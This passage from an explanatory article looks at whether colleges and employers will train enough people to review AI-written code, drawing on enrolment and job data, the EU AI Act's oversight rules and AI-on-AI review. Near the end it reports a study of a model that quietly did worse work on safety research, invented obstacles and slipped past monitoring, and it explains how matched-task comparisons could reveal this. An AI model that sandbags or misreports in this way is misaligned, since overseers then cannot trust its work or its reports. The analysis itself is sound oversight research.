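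The decline looks less alarming over a longer period. The University of Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, which is still nearly double the 2015 figure. Some students have moved to related subjects. Nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and the statistics they learn in those degrees prepares them well for testing models.

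More students also want to study some computing without majoring in it, as the title of ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) suggests. Some of them may become nurses or insurance specialists who notice when an AI-written program breaks a rule of their profession. Smaller classes could also help with training, because a department that lost 12% of its students but kept its staff could spend longer on each oral code review.

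### First jobs are harder to find

Graduates also need jobs where they can practise. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports an unemployment rate of about 7.1% for recent computer science and computer engineering graduates. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have jobs. AI is not the only reason. Unusually many students took computing degrees during the boom, and software vacancies on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

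Colleges say that most of their graduates find work, increasingly at smaller companies that want help with AI. Jack Zemke, a Tulane University graduate, got his first job at a civil engineering firm that wanted an AI "evangelist". Such a job is a good opportunity, but the graduate may be the only person at the firm able to judge what an AI system has written, and may have nobody more experienced to learn from.

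Employers seem to want experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment has fallen by 20%. Stanford economists found that AI is affecting entry-level jobs most, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

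TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes a result that differs from Stanford's, and Hale's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (2026) reports that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. These findings and Stanford's could both be right if AI has reduced hiring in a few occupations, such as software development, that make up too small a share of graduate jobs to affect the total. The supply of code reviewers depends on software jobs rather than on graduate employment overall.

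### Would fewer junior jobs mean fewer reviewers later?

Today's experienced reviewers started as juniors and learned on the job. If companies hire fewer juniors now, there may be too few experienced reviewers in five or ten years, when AI systems will probably do much more of the work. A single company has little reason to prevent this, because competitors could hire the people it paid to train.

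This worry depends on two assumptions, the first being that junior jobs produce good reviewers. Kaufman and Murali's experiment counts against this, because the experienced programmers did no better than the others, but they were judging short functions with everything they needed on the screen. Sumner had to recognise when 64 copies of Claude were going wrong in a program of half a million lines, and his years with Bun must have helped.

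The other assumption is that companies will need as many reviewers as they do now. If one engineer can supervise work that would have taken three engineers a year, fewer engineers might be enough. But when code is easier to produce, there can also be more of it to supervise. Sumner says his team would never have attempted the port by hand, so it added a million lines of code to maintain rather than replacing three engineers.

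Companies could also keep junior jobs but change the work involved. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study said that juniors left alone with AI sometimes take a bad solution to the wrong problem much further than they otherwise would. Vella and Blincoe suggest that teams supervise juniors' AI work more deliberately. For example, a junior could review an agent's change, then compare notes with a senior colleague who had reviewed it separately. That would take more of the senior's time, which companies are already short of. Universities have a similar problem. One instructor at the July workshop doubted that her teaching assistants could recognise poor code.

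### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them.

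The Act also requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. It expects them to stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output, which is close to overreliance. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, given the experiments in which students distrusted AI-written code and accepted it anyway.

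Coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, so the Act doesn't require anybody to review ordinary AI-written software. The Act does create a need for overseers in banks, personnel departments and schools, but most of them will not be programmers. A European university that used an AI examiner like Bar-Ilan's to mark students would probably fall under the rules, and would have to train somebody to judge the marks and give that person the authority to change them.

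The Act does not specify which degree, exam or number of hours makes a person competent. Authority may be as hard to provide as competence. A new graduate could notice that a hiring system was rejecting good candidates and still not be allowed to switch it off.

Employers now have more time to prepare for the duties on high-risk systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A student who began a three-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2029, after both dates, so the first overseers under the Act will mostly be people who already have jobs, and their employers will have to train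 them.

### Will models review the models?

If AI systems can check one another, a shortage of human reviewers may not matter much. AI systems already find nearly all the faults in small benchmark programs, and Claude reviewers found subtle errors in the much larger Bun port. In one case, the new code gave a library some memory to release later, but Rust released it immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was gone and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer found the problem from the change alone, which few new graduates would have done. A model can also review every change in a million lines this way, which no team of people could do.

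People will probably read much less code in projects with strong tests, and at Bun they already do. But reviewing code doesn't settle what a program should do. The Zig version of Bun ignored an extra byte at the end of certain text files, whereas the Rust version crashed on them. Crashing is bad for users, but silently ignoring damaged data can also be wrong, for example in medical records. Sumner's team easily chose the old behaviour because users already relied on it, but in a new program somebody would have to decide what should happen.

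Models can also help by asking the user about such cases or drafting a specification that covers them. The user then has to understand the question and know the answer, which may depend more on knowledge of the field than on programming skill. So the argument that people must still judge specifications and intent is strong, but it doesn't show that those people need computer science degrees.

AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the models they review, especially when both are copies of the same model, as at Bun. Some of those weaknesses are unrelated to skill. In November, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety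 research and others as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect what the model was doing.

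Tests of correctness would not have revealed the problem either, because a test can show that a program is wrong, but not that the model could have written a better one. Most attempts failed in both versions, and each failure looked like an ordinary failure on a hard task. With 50 items of each kind, a supervisor would expect about five successes in the safety version and eight in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The supervisor would need roughly 490 items of each kind to detect the gap reliably.

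A person could run that comparison without reading any of the code. They would need to suspect that a task's description might affect the quality of the work, write two versions of the task that differed only in the description, and collect enough results to tell a real difference from chance. The Saarland seminar, where students designed their own experiments on AI assistants, is the closest preparation for this among the courses described so far.
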